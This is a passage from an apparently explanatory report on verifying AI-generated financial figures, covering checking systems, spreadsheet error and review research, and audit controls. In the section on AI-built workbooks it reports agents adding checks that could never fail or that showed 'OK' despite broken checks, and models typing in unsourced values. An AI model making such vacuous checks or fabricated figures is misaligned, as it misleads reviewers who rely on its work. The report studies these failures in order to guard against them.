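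Of the 85 labelled numbers it certified, 78 were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84 to 97%). But it certified only 23% of all the results in the papers. Among those it left out, the labellers could trace 57% in one sample and 72% in the other.

These rates imply a lot of manual work. If the checker performed equally well on a monthly report with 200 figures, it would certify 46, of which about four would be wrong, and leave 154 for people to check. Between 88 and 111 of those 154 would be correct.

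Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, received the same evidence as the labellers. It accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The checker accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers. In a test on numbers that nobody had used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. A company could therefore let figures through when both methods accept them, and use the model's output to sort the rest for review.

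The word-matching step would work poorly on a dashboard. Its score for a sentence and a stored value is:

shared words / (√all distinct words × √words in the sentence)

The false claim "West revenue third quarter: 3.10" and the stored label "South revenue Q3 ledger" share one word out of seven. The claim has four words, so the score is 1 / (√7 × √4), or 0.19, which is above 0.12. If none of the ten nearby wrong numbers matches anything in the retailer's small table, the checker certifies the South's revenue as the West's.

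Word matching works reasonably well on result files from experiments because their labels differ clearly from one another, but rows in a company table may differ by a single word. The company also doesn't need word matching, because its records can store the entity, measure and period in separate fields that can be compared exactly.

Zhu and colleagues used filings, which follow public rules, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues used scientific papers, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to company dashboards. Nobody seems to have published comparable rates for internal reports. The pattern of few copying errors and more misattributed figures is more likely to hold, because the two studies found it in very different documents.

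### Two systems that refuse unsupported numbers

Solatorio's renderer displays unsupported numbers without a mark. Two systems from 2026 do not approve or display such numbers. They take the value they treat as correct from different sources, and this difference matters more than how strict they are.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks a model's answer by calculating the correct one separately. A language model may propose the formula, but the system uses it only if the question, the company's filing or a list of standard definitions supports it. For Apple's operating expenses in 2025, the system finds two components in the filing's tagged data, 34,550 million dollars for research and 27,601 million for selling and administration, and adds them to get 62,151 million. A *solver*, a program that tests whether a set of equations can all be true, then compares this total with the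 model's answer, allowing for rounding.

The result is "verified", "violated" or "abstain". The system abstains when it can't establish the facts or the formula. In tests with six answer models and three sets of questions, it never accepted an answer known to be wrong. The results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six, also show the cost:

| Question set | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No decision | Wrong answers accepted |
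|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| TAT-DQA | 403 | 282 | 28 | 80 | 0 |
| FinanceBench | 67 | 34 | 6 | 20 | 0 |

On the first set, GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers. The system rejected all three, but it also rejected 37 correct ones. In one of these false rejections, the system made a binding error itself by comparing a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026.

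Zero wrong acceptances among 560 is good evidence, but the test is weak because there were so few wrong answers to catch. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, are more convincing because the system rejected about 460 wrong answers and accepted none. The first question set also suits the system, since Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same formulas in the filings that the system uses for checking. On the other two sets, the system made no decision on 20 to 30% of GPT-5.5's answers.

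*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary Python code to calculate the figures and record them as notes. A small language model, Mistral-7B, turns the notes into an answer. A validator then rejects the draft if it contains a number that isn't in the notes or cites a note or passage that doesn't exist. The model gets one more try, and if that fails too, the system fills in a fixed template from the notes.

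This stops the model from adding numbers of its own, but it doesn't catch notes about the wrong company. When someone asked how NVIDIA's revenue had changed, the answer gave revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6% on the quarter. Those figures came from notes about AMD, a competitor, because the prototype was still reading a file of sample data. Every number matched the notes, and the validator passed the draft at the first attempt. A question about Alphabet also produced an answer based on AMD's data.

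The validator couldn't have caught this because it compared the answer with the same notes the model had used. Rajpurohit and colleagues tested this weakness with 60 questions about company filings. For each question, they changed one figure in the passage the model would read, for example by multiplying it by 1.18. A check against the altered passage caught 35% of the wrong answers, those with a figure that wasn't in the passage. A check against the original passage caught 77%.

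The 77% is an upper limit because the researchers gave the checker the right passage, which a working system would have to find. Asking the model five times did not help either, because its answers agreed with each other about as often as before and the majority answer was never right. These were small models, and Mistral-7B was right only half the time even with unaltered passages, so the gap between the two checks is more informative than either rate.

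The retailer's checker must therefore not read the same table as the model. If the gap-filling job has written 2.00m into the revenue table, a check against that table will pass. A separate query to the ledger returns nothing for West, so the figure correctly stays "unchecked: no ledger data yet".

### The order of checks

A company can combine these methods into four steps, with the cheapest first.

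**1. Value.** The program looks up the record cited for the figure and applies the one-sided rounding rule. It should also compare the sign and any word that gives a direction. In Zhu and colleagues' test, 20 of the 350 changes that passed the value check were in the wrong direction, such as a rise where the reference answer was a fall. If no record is cited, the program should send the figure straight to a person and not search for a matching number.

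**2. Binding.** The program checks that five fields match between the figure and its source: entity, measure, period, unit and scope. This step deserves the most effort because it addresses the most common error in both studies. Scope is the field most likely to be missing, so the company may have to add it to its records first.

**3. Derivation.** For a calculated figure, such as the 12.00m total or the 9.1% growth rate, the program recomputes the result from records that have passed the first two steps. It uses the formula in the company's metric definition, because the model's own formula may be wrong.

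Checking figures against each other is a useful addition, but it misses many errors. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) planted 1,942 errors in the financial statements of 43 companies. A program with 15 fixed accounting rules caught 52.8% of them and raised no false alarms. Whether it caught an error depended on which line Panda had changed, and hardly at all on the size of the change. With 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct statement, because some of the added rules assumed that the visible lines added up to the total.

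Language models often made the same kind of mistake. In nine of fourteen test runs, they reported errors in 95 to 100% of the correct statements. One run raised no false alarms and found 79% of the planted errors when the figures were rounded as in a real filing, so a model can do this job, but a company should try it on correct statements first. (A later section covers how to test a checker by sampling.)

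**4. Human review.** People review the figures that the program could not settle, starting with those that could change a headline. For the retailer, they check the West figure first because the growth rate depends on it. The reviewer should see the figure, its record and the step that failed, so that nobody has to repeat the whole search.

The status should describe what happened at each step:

| Result of the check | Verification status | What to do |
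|---|---|---|
| Value, binding and any formula agree | "Matched to ledger" | Display the figure |
| The record has a different value | "Differs from ledger by 0.13m" | Hold the figure until someone has looked at both |
| The record is for another region or period | "Record does not fit" | Find the right record |
| No record exists | "Unchecked: no ledger data yet" | Display it as an estimate, or leave it out |

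A figure can fail the check and still be correct, either because it lacks a record or because the checker looked in the wrong place. Most of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker left uncertified were traceable. Even when Hall and colleagues' system rejected a strong model's answer outright, it was usually wrong. A program that deleted every failed figure would remove many correct ones, which would give staff a good reason to switch it off.

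## How often spreadsheets are wrong and how much review catches

When a program can't tell whether a figure is right, a person has to check it. A company therefore needs to know how often people make mistakes with figures and how many they find. Spreadsheets offer the best evidence, because researchers have audited real ones and run experiments on them for decades. People get most cells right, but reviewers miss about four in ten of the errors they are looking for.

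### Error rates in experiments and audits

The usual measure of spreadsheet error is the *cell error rate*, the percentage of cells that contain an error. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) compiles 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Programmers have a similar error rate, with faults in 1.9 to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of software inspections.

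Experience with spreadsheets seems to do little to reduce errors. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) cites an experiment in which error rates did not differ significantly among undergraduates, MBA students with little spreadsheet experience and MBA students with at least 250 hours.

A low error rate per cell can still mean errors in nearly every workbook. Panko also compiled intensive audits of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using, and the auditors found errors in 94% of them. Commercial firms did most of these audits. Companies probably don't pay to audit simple or unimportant spreadsheets, so the 94% may not apply to all spreadsheets.

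### What counts as an error

Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers define errors differently. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) combines older and newer audits and reports errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. Some of those audits counted only "serious" or "major" errors, and most of the older ones used methods that would miss the majority of errors. The newer audits found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets.

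Researchers also disagree about how to count an error that spreads to other cells. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) counts it once, in the cell where it occurred, even if it was copied or made other cells wrong. Other researchers count every affected cell. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that in one audit of 50 workbooks, an error affected about ten cells on average. At that average, a workbook with 1,000 formula cells and five errors has an error rate of 0.5% by the first method and 5% by the second.

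Researchers also disagree about *hard-coding*, or typing a number into a formula instead of linking to the cell that holds it. The result may be correct now but wrong after the next update. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) report in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* that their earlier audit of 50 workbooks found errors in 0.8 to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition. Panko gives their rate as 0.9% without hard-coding and points out that they spent only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, whereas commercial audits took one person about a week.

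Many errors also do no harm. Powell and colleagues audited 25 further workbooks from five organisations and discussed each suspicious cell with the person who had built the workbook. Of 381 issues, 117 were errors, found in 16 of the workbooks. Correcting 47 of them changed nothing, often because the wrong cell and the right cell contained the same value. Most of the others changed a result by less than 10%, but four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error was over $100 million.

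Researchers often repeat that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) traces this number to interviews with two professional spreadsheet auditors, so it is an informed guess.

### How errors add up along a chain

The last figure in a chain of calculations depends on every cell before it. If each of *n* formulas has a chance *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

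1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Correctness is not enough* (2008) applies this formula to real spreadsheets and gets chances of 78 to 97%. For a chain of 200 cells, it gives:

| Error rate per cell | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 3.9% | 7.8 | Over 99.9% |

The 200 cells should be formulas that someone wrote separately, since copying a formula down a column adds few new chances for error. Business workbooks are easily large enough to contain 200 such formulas. The largest public collection of spreadsheets from a company comes from Enron, the bankrupt energy firm. *Enron versus EUSES* (2015) describes the collection, which has more than 15,000 spreadsheets and became available when investigators released the company's emails. Panko cites a count of 20.3 million formula cells in 9,120 of these files, or about 2,200 per file. The count does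 not measure how many of the formulas are wrong.

### What reviewers find and miss

To measure how much review catches, researchers usually plant errors in a spreadsheet and ask people to find them. Panko reports that across nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors on average.

Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, planted 42 errors in a workbook of payroll, office expenses and projections. Thirteen professionals, most of them accountants, corrected 72% of the errors, and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%. The professionals did better mainly on errors in formulas and breaches of company rules, such as overtime for someone who wasn't eligible. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises an earlier experiment that found no advantage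 for experienced spreadsheet users, so it remains uncertain how much experience helps in review.

Software recorded which cells each participant in Bishop and McDaid's experiment opened. People who looked at more cells corrected more errors, and the number of cells viewed accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. Participants who found an error did not always fix it correctly. One formula took its input from the wrong cell on another sheet. 38% of the professionals corrected it, while 46% noticed the problem but replaced the formula with another wrong one.

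Detection also depends heavily on the type of error. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, reprint results from an experiment by Warren Anderson. In it, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors, and Anderson ran 11 auditing tools on the same sheet. These are some of the results:

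| Planted error | Found by people | Flagged by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Range too short | 52% | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Wrong number typed in as data | 32% | 0% |
| Sum of values that should not be added | 17% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Average for all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

The result for typed-in data is the most relevant to AI-generated figures. Two thirds of the people missed the wrong number, and none of the tools flagged it. A tool can detect a formula that differs from its neighbours, but it has nothing to compare a typed 2.00 with.

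Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used spreadsheets in which students had made their own mistakes. People found about as many errors as in the earlier experiments, but Excel's error checker and a commercial tool were almost useless. (A later section covers planted errors as a way to test labels.)

Reviewers also tend to overestimate how well they have done. Panko reports that every study of the question has found overconfidence, and suggests that people remember the errors they fixed but cannot count the ones they missed. In an unpublished study, developers asked whether their spreadsheet contained an error often cited the time they had spent testing it. Panko thinks testing should take 20 to 40% of development resources, but when asked whether they spent that much of their time on it, the developers typically said that would be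 crazy. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor basis for a "verified" label, which is another reason for the verification status to name the check someone carried out.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

At a 1% error rate, the chain of 200 cells would contain two errors on average. A reviewer who catches 60% of them would leave an average of 0.8, and a second independent reviewer who also catches 60% would leave 0.32. The chance that at least one error remains falls from 87% to 55% after the first review and 27% after the second. This assumes that reviewers correct everything they find without adding new mistakes.

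Independence rarely holds, as experiments with three reviewers show:

| Experiment | One person | Three people, if independent | Three people, result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and McDaid's students | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Panko's 1999 experiment | 63% | 95% | 83% |

In Panko's experiment, people worked alone and then met as a group. Bishop and McDaid instead took every possible combination of three students and counted the errors that at least one of the three had corrected. The students tended to miss the same errors, even though they had no group discussion in which to influence each other.

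This happens because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the chain contains one easy error that 90% of reviewers find and one hard error that 30% find. The average detection rate is still 60%, and the first reviewer leaves an average of 0.8 errors (0.1 + 0.7). But the second leaves 0.50 (0.01 + 0.49) instead of 0.32, and nearly all of that is the hard error.

Ordinary working conditions make two reviewers more likely to miss the same errors. The second may read less carefully after seeing the first one's signature. Both may work from the same faulty extract or share the same mistaken idea of what "revenue" includes. A second reviewer is more useful when they check different evidence, for example by comparing West's revenue with bank deposits while the first reviewer checks the formulas.

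### JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheet

In 2012 JPMorgan's chief investment office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The office monitored its portfolio with *value at risk*, an estimate of a loss that the portfolio should rarely exceed. In its January 2013 report, the bank partly blamed a formula error that lowered this estimate, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013).

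Thorne and Collins (2026) explain in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* that the formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the change of 10 should have been divided by 105, which gives 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every change appeared half as large as it was and the portfolio looked less risky.

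The formula used the right cells, so a reviewer who checked only that would have passed it. The result was also plausible. Testing the formula with 100 and 110 and comparing its result with an answer worked out by hand would have caught the error.

Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the loss, which called the model "untested, unautomated, error prone". Someone had to upload trading data by hand every day. The man who developed the model at the portfolio manager's request also operated it, so the bank had no independent check on it. The formula weakened one of the warnings about the huge position the traders had built up, but it did not cause the loss by itself.

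### The Reinhart–Rogoff average

Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that countries grow much more slowly when public debt is above 90% of GDP. Governments often cited this result when defending spending cuts. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, the published average growth above that level of debt was −0.1% a year.

Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated the average as 2.2%. They found that the averaging formula in the working spreadsheet left out five of the 20 countries because its range stopped too early. Comparing the number of rows in the range with the number of countries would have caught this in seconds.

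The short range explains little of the difference, though it is the best-known error. Herndon and colleagues attributed about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points to it, in combination with other errors. The rest came mainly from data that Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded and from how they weighted the countries. A row count would have found neither, because both were choices of method that the formulas carried out correctly. Only an independent recalculation from the underlying data, three years after publication, showed how much they mattered.

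### Errors in workbooks that AI agents build

Tests of AI agents usually score whole workbooks, so the results don't translate directly into cell error rates. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents 101 financial models to build from scratch. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, the most accurate agent got every answer right in 59% of the workbooks. When the researchers also scored qualities such as how easily a reviewer could follow the formulas, only 16% of the best agent's workbooks passed.

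People may do no better than 59%, though Poeltl and colleagues did not test them on the same tasks. One wrong answer fails the whole workbook, and one of the tasks had 130 questions. A person who makes errors in 1% of cells would have a 59% chance of getting a chain of about 50 formulas right, and many of these spreadsheet models are probably longer.

Among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the workbooks with wrong answers failed because the agent misread the instructions or lacked professional judgement. One agent, for example, counted a full monthly salary twice a month. Another 13% failed because of mistakes in building or delivering the workbook, such as including 45 loan payments instead of 46.

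Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) found a similar pattern in October. When Claude Fable 5.1 built Excel models from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even when the values in those cells are wrong. A reviewer who checks such a workbook formula by formula will find most formulas correct and may wrongly conclude that the results are too.

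### How a model's errors differ from human slips

A fabricated value leaves no broken formula to find. If a model types 2.00 into West's cell, the total still adds up the right four cells, and the growth formula still divides by the right number. People also type wrong values. In 1995, a tax accountant at Fidelity left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss, one of the 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures that Thorne and Collins analysed. A reviewer could have compared that entry with the correct figure, which existed somewhere, but a fabricated value has no original to compare it with.

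Powell and colleagues found that most spreadsheets don't document their data, and that even the original developer would have difficulty checking it. With an origin label such as "stated by a language model without a source", a reviewer would at least know which cell to check.

Hard-coding also deserves more suspicion when a model does it. *MBABench* (2026) describes an agent that typed the ratio 0.26 into a formula for overheads instead of linking to the table of assumptions. A formula with a typed constant looks the same whether the model copied the number from the table or made it up, so the problem may be more serious than the poor practice an auditor might see in a person's workbook.

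Human errors tend to be scattered, while a model can repeat one mistake everywhere. If each of 200 cells has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong cells is two, and the chance of at least one error is 87%. If instead there is a 1% chance that a model misunderstands "revenue" and gets all 200 cells wrong, the expected number is still two, but the chance of any error is 1%. A reviewer who knows the correct definition would find this mistake by checking a few cells, but one who shares the misunderstanding would miss it even after checking all 200.

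A model can also give a wrong number along with a fluent explanation and reassuring checks. In one workbook that Poeltl and colleagues examined, an agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years. It then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which could never fail because an average always lies in that range. In another workbook, the overall status showed "OK" even when some checks were broken, because its formula counted only cells containing the word "FAIL" and ignored Excel's error messages. A reviewer should therefore change an input to an absurd value and see whether the checks respond.

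Using a second model as reviewer has had limited success so far. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) gave eight models 100 workbooks with planted errors and did not say where the errors were. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, fully repaired 12 workbooks and corrected about half of the affected cells overall. It restored 87% of the cells affected by wrong signs but only 40% of those affected by hard-coded numbers. Newer models have replaced all eight and may do better. But without the ledger, even a much stronger model could not tell whether West took 2.00m or 1.50m.

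## Adapting financial-reporting controls to model-generated figures

Accountants expect some figures to be wrong and reviewers to miss some of the errors, so they rely on *internal control over financial reporting*, the rules, permissions and checks that keep serious errors and fraud out of a company's financial statements. Most of these controls can also be used for model-generated figures, but a few stop working when a model produces the numbers.

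### Section 404 and the COSO framework

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a), reprinted in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, requires managers to take responsibility for financial-reporting controls in each annual report and to assess whether those controls are effective at the end of the year. Section 404(b) adds a report by the outside auditor, though smaller listed companies and "emerging growth companies" are exempt, according to PolicyRisk.

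In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed extending that exemption to another 26.7% of registered companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Managers would still have to make their own assessment, as Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* explains. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that lighter rules meant to help new companies temporarily would become the permanent default for most.

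Section 404 does not cover a dashboard that only the retailer's managers see. It becomes relevant if the retailer is listed in the US and West's estimate goes into the ledger, or if accountants use the dashboard to check the accounts. Otherwise the retailer can borrow whichever controls are useful.

The law doesn't list the controls a company needs, so most companies use a framework published in 2013 by COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. COSO is a joint project of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its framework has five components:

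| Component | What it covers | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Who is responsible, and whether managers take controls seriously | The gap-filling job has a named owner |
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong | A feed fails and the estimate is far too high |
| Control activities | The checks themselves | A second person approves the estimate |
| Information and communication | Whether people get what they need to know | Readers see that West is an estimate |
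| Monitoring | Whether the checks still work | Someone compares past estimates with the ledger |

A *preventive* control stops an error before it reaches a report, and a *detective* control finds one already in it. For example, a database that rejects revenue figures with no source is a preventive control. An origin label becomes part of a preventive control if software uses it to block publication, and part of a detective control if someone uses it to list the figures to recheck. The label on its own is neither, because a reader can see "estimated" and do nothing about it.

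Companies need both preventive and detective controls because a preventive control can act only on a figure that someone tries to enter. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026), commissioned by COSO, describes an accounting team whose model estimated expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the model failed to record the monthly cost. The team had no wrong figure to label or block, and it noticed the gap only when it compared actual and expected costs at month-end.

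### What auditors require

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the US. Its rules for company reports, estimates and journal entries apply however the company produced the figures, including when it used a model.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses a report made by the company, such as a list of sales by region, should test whether the report is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. The auditor should also judge whether it is detailed enough. PCAOB inspectors linked 17% of the deficiencies they found in the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles to weak testing of such data. At the retailer, a completeness test would show that the ledger data behind the 12.00m figure contain no sales from West.

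The PCAOB also warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. Asking a language model five times for West's revenue therefore adds very little support for the figure.

For financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must also find out how a company handled electronic information from outsiders and whether the company changed that information, according to the PCAOB (2025). If a model reads suppliers' invoices, the retailer should keep the original files so that an auditor can compare them with the amounts the model extracted.

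**Estimates.** The PCAOB's *AS 2501* gives auditors three ways to test an estimate, which they can combine:

| Method | For West's 2.00m |
|---|---|
| Test the company's process | Rerun the statistical model on the same twelve quarters and question its assumptions |
| Develop an independent expectation | Work out revenue from West's bank deposits and card receipts |
| Examine later events | Compare the estimate with the ledger once the feed recovers |

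Deposits and card receipts of 2.34m, including 20% tax, would imply revenue of about 1.95m before allowing for refunds and payments in transit. If a language model stated the 2.00m without a source, the auditor would have no process to test and would have to use one of the other two methods. Auditors should also ask why a company changed its method, so the retailer needs to record why it switches models.

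In an issue of *Audit Focus* about estimates, PCAOB staff warn that auditors may anchor on management's number. The retailer's own reviewers could anchor on the model's 2.00m in the same way, so they should work out their own figure of 1.95m before they see it.

A journal entry records an amount in the ledger. Tills and payroll systems create most entries automatically, but people can also make them by hand. Because fraud often involves improper entries, auditors look for suspicious features. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) on journal entries lists several, including round numbers, missing explanations, entries at the end of a period and entries by people who don't normally make them. An entry of 2,000,000 for West, posted by an AI agent on 30 September without a description, would have all four.

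A match is only a reason to ask questions, and a good record can make them quick to answer. But if the agent posts under a clerk's login, a search for unusual users won't find the entry, so every agent needs its own account. Auditors also examine adjustments outside the ledger, such as changes people make while combining reports. A value that a model adds to a dashboard is much like one of these adjustments.

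### Guidance on generative AI

COSO released its guidance on generative AI in February 2026, and KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes it as applicable to all entities. Emett advises companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. The most useful idea is *AI reliance*, which occurs when managers use AI output as part of their evidence that a financial-reporting control works.

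Suppose an AI system matches journal entries to supporting documents. The company is relying on the AI if a manager approves the entries based only on its output, but not if someone repeats the match for all the entries, or for a sample, and documents the result. When the company relies on the AI, it should keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose any sample, and show how it resolved exceptions.

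The guidance isn't law, and Emett asks for documentation in proportion to the importance of the use, aiming for "traceability, not paperwork". EY overstates the guidance by describing it as requiring real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgements.

The American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' association, issued a practice aid in October 2026. It advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Auditors are therefore likely to ask companies for a list of their AI uses. Many companies may not be ready, since Deloitte says that just 25% of organisations report a fully implemented AI governance programme.

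Other statements are mostly about auditors' own tools. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, and PwC has stressed human oversight of the AI it uses for audits (Cohn, 2026, *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*). The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). His opinion doesn't give companies a rule to follow.

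### Which spreadsheet controls still work

Finance departments already have routines for controlling spreadsheets. Seven are common, and they don't all work for model-generated figures.

**Inventory and risk ranking** work well for AI-generated figures too. A company lists the spreadsheets that feed its reports and ranks them by the damage an error could do. Emett recommends keeping a similar list for AI, which records the owner, purpose, data sources, model and importance of each use, and searching regularly for unapproved uses. The list should record uses rather than files, because an employee can open an assistant in a carefully checked workbook and change the workbook within a minute.

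**Separate areas for inputs, calculations and outputs** can also be used here, with a fourth area for model-generated values. The retailer would keep West's 2.00m in a table of estimates, and the gap-filling job would not have permission to write to the ledger table. The dashboard would combine the two tables and label each figure by its source table, so nobody would have to remember to add the label.

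**Colour conventions** don't distinguish invented figures from sourced ones if the model applies the colours. Many analysts show typed-in values in blue and formulas in black. A model that follows this convention can make up 2.00 and correctly colour it blue, just like an amount a clerk copied from a bank statement. Colour helps only if separate software sets it from the figure's stored origin label.

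**Cell locking** needs to change because people usually lock formulas and leave input cells open, and a fabricated value would go in an input cell. An assistant may also be able to unlock whatever its user can unlock. The retailer should instead control which accounts can write values, and lock the settings that determine those values, such as the model version and the publication threshold. Emett similarly recommends locking the settings for automated posting so that no one can change them alone.

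**Version control** has to cover the model and prompt as well as the file, because old copies of a workbook show that an empty cell became 2.00 but not which model or prompt produced the number. Emett would also keep a version history for prompts and data connections, with a plan for restoring earlier versions. A supplier can also update its software without the company changing anything. In one of Emett's cases, an update to text-recognition software made a tool worse at reading contracts. A quarterly check revealed the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. The retailer could rerun its estimates for past quarters after every update, but it may not be able to restore the old model if the supplier has withdrawn it.

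**Reconciliation to the ledger**, which means comparing a report's totals with the ledger's, can confirm a figure only where the ledger has a total. It has none for West. But the retailer can still use it to find figures without labels:

dashboard total − ledger total − approved estimates = 0

Here the result is 12.00 − 10.00 − 2.00 = 0. If an assistant changed East from 2.70m to 3.00m, the result would be 0.30m and someone would have to find out why. The retailer should run the check for each region, because swapping North's and South's figures leaves the total unchanged. A result of zero doesn't mean that the estimate is right, since it would still be zero if West's true revenue were 1.50m.

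**Independent review** needs independent evidence as well as another person. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control, tells auditors not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. A model that checks its own estimate has a similar problem. Emett suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, which can reveal inconsistencies. But if both models have only West's twelve earlier quarters, neither estimate can account for a power cut that closed some of the shops. The reviewer should therefore have the bank deposits and card receipts.

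### A control for West's revenue

The retailer could combine these ideas in one written rule:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| When does it apply? | West's ledger data are incomplete at 06:00 on 2 October |
| Who may enter a value? | The gap-filling job, under its own account and only in the estimates table |
| What evidence does the retailer keep? | Record q3-west-01, the estimates and actual revenue for twelve earlier quarters, the feed's error log, and bank and card receipts |
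| What blocks publication? | A plausible range for growth that is more than 2 percentage points wide |
| Who signs? | The head of group reporting, or the finance director for an exception to the block |
| When does approval expire? | 16 October, unless the head of group reporting renews it on new evidence |
| When does the ledger replace the estimate? | When the ledger has every West shop for every trading day |

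West's regional manager can supply information but can't sign, because a high estimate would make the region look good. The person who maintains the model can't sign either, because *segregation of duties* means that nobody both produces a figure and approves it.

The threshold depends on the plausible range for West, which runs from 1.40m to 2.30m based on the errors in earlier quarters. The width of the range for growth is:

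(2.30 − 1.40) / 11.00 = 8.2 percentage points

That is well over the limit of 2 points, so the software blocks the headline "Revenue grew 9.1%". It can still publish "Revenue grew by between 3.6% and 11.8%, with West estimated", and West's 2.00m can stay in the regional table with its label. Blocking the whole dashboard would also hide the ledger figures for three regions.

The limit of 2 points, which corresponds to a range of 0.22m in revenue, is only an example. The retailer should set the limit at the smallest difference that would change a decision. The test has to cover all the estimates in a headline together, or someone could split West into 25 shop estimates that each pass.

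### Replacing the estimate

A feed can recover in stages, so the retailer should not replace the estimate as soon as some data arrive. Suppose West has 25 shops that opened on all 92 days of the quarter, so the ledger should contain 2,300 daily totals. If only 1,840 have arrived, with revenue of 1.58m, a program that uses ledger data whenever any are available would show 1.58m as West's revenue. Growth would appear as 5.3%, and the figure would be labelled as coming from the ledger. The retailer can prevent this by counting the daily totals before replacing the estimate.

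If the estimate appeared only on the dashboard, a second record with 1.98m is enough. If accountants also put the estimate in the ledger, they need a correcting entry. In double-entry bookkeeping, each entry has equal debits and credits. A credit increases revenue and a debit reduces it. Leaving out sales tax, the entries are:

| Entry | Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the estimate, 30 September | Takings awaiting posting | 2,000,000 | |
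| | Revenue, West | | 2,000,000 |
| 2. Reverse the estimate | Revenue, West | 2,000,000 | |
| | Takings awaiting posting | | 2,000,000 |
| 3. Record the actual sales | Cash and card receipts | 1,980,000 | |
| | Revenue, West | | 1,980,000 |

The second entry is the correction. Without it, the ledger would count both the estimate and the actual sales, and West's revenue would be 3.98m. Correcting only the 20,000 difference would not be enough, because the tills post the full 1.98m when the feed recovers. The description of the first two entries should include the record number, q3-west-01, so an auditor can find the evidence.

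All three entries belong in the third quarter if it is still open. If it has closed, the accountants can put both the reversal and the actual sales in the fourth quarter, which lowers that quarter's revenue by 0.02m. They would normally do this only for a small difference, because a large one might require correcting the published accounts. If the program backdates the sales but not the reversal, the third quarter shows 3.98m for West and the fourth starts at −2.00m.

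The retailer also adds the 0.02m error to the model's history, which slightly improves the next range. One good estimate does not show that the control works. The PCAOB notes that a company can have a *material weakness*, a control failure that could let a serious misstatement through, even when its accounts contain none.

### When the control costs more than the model saves

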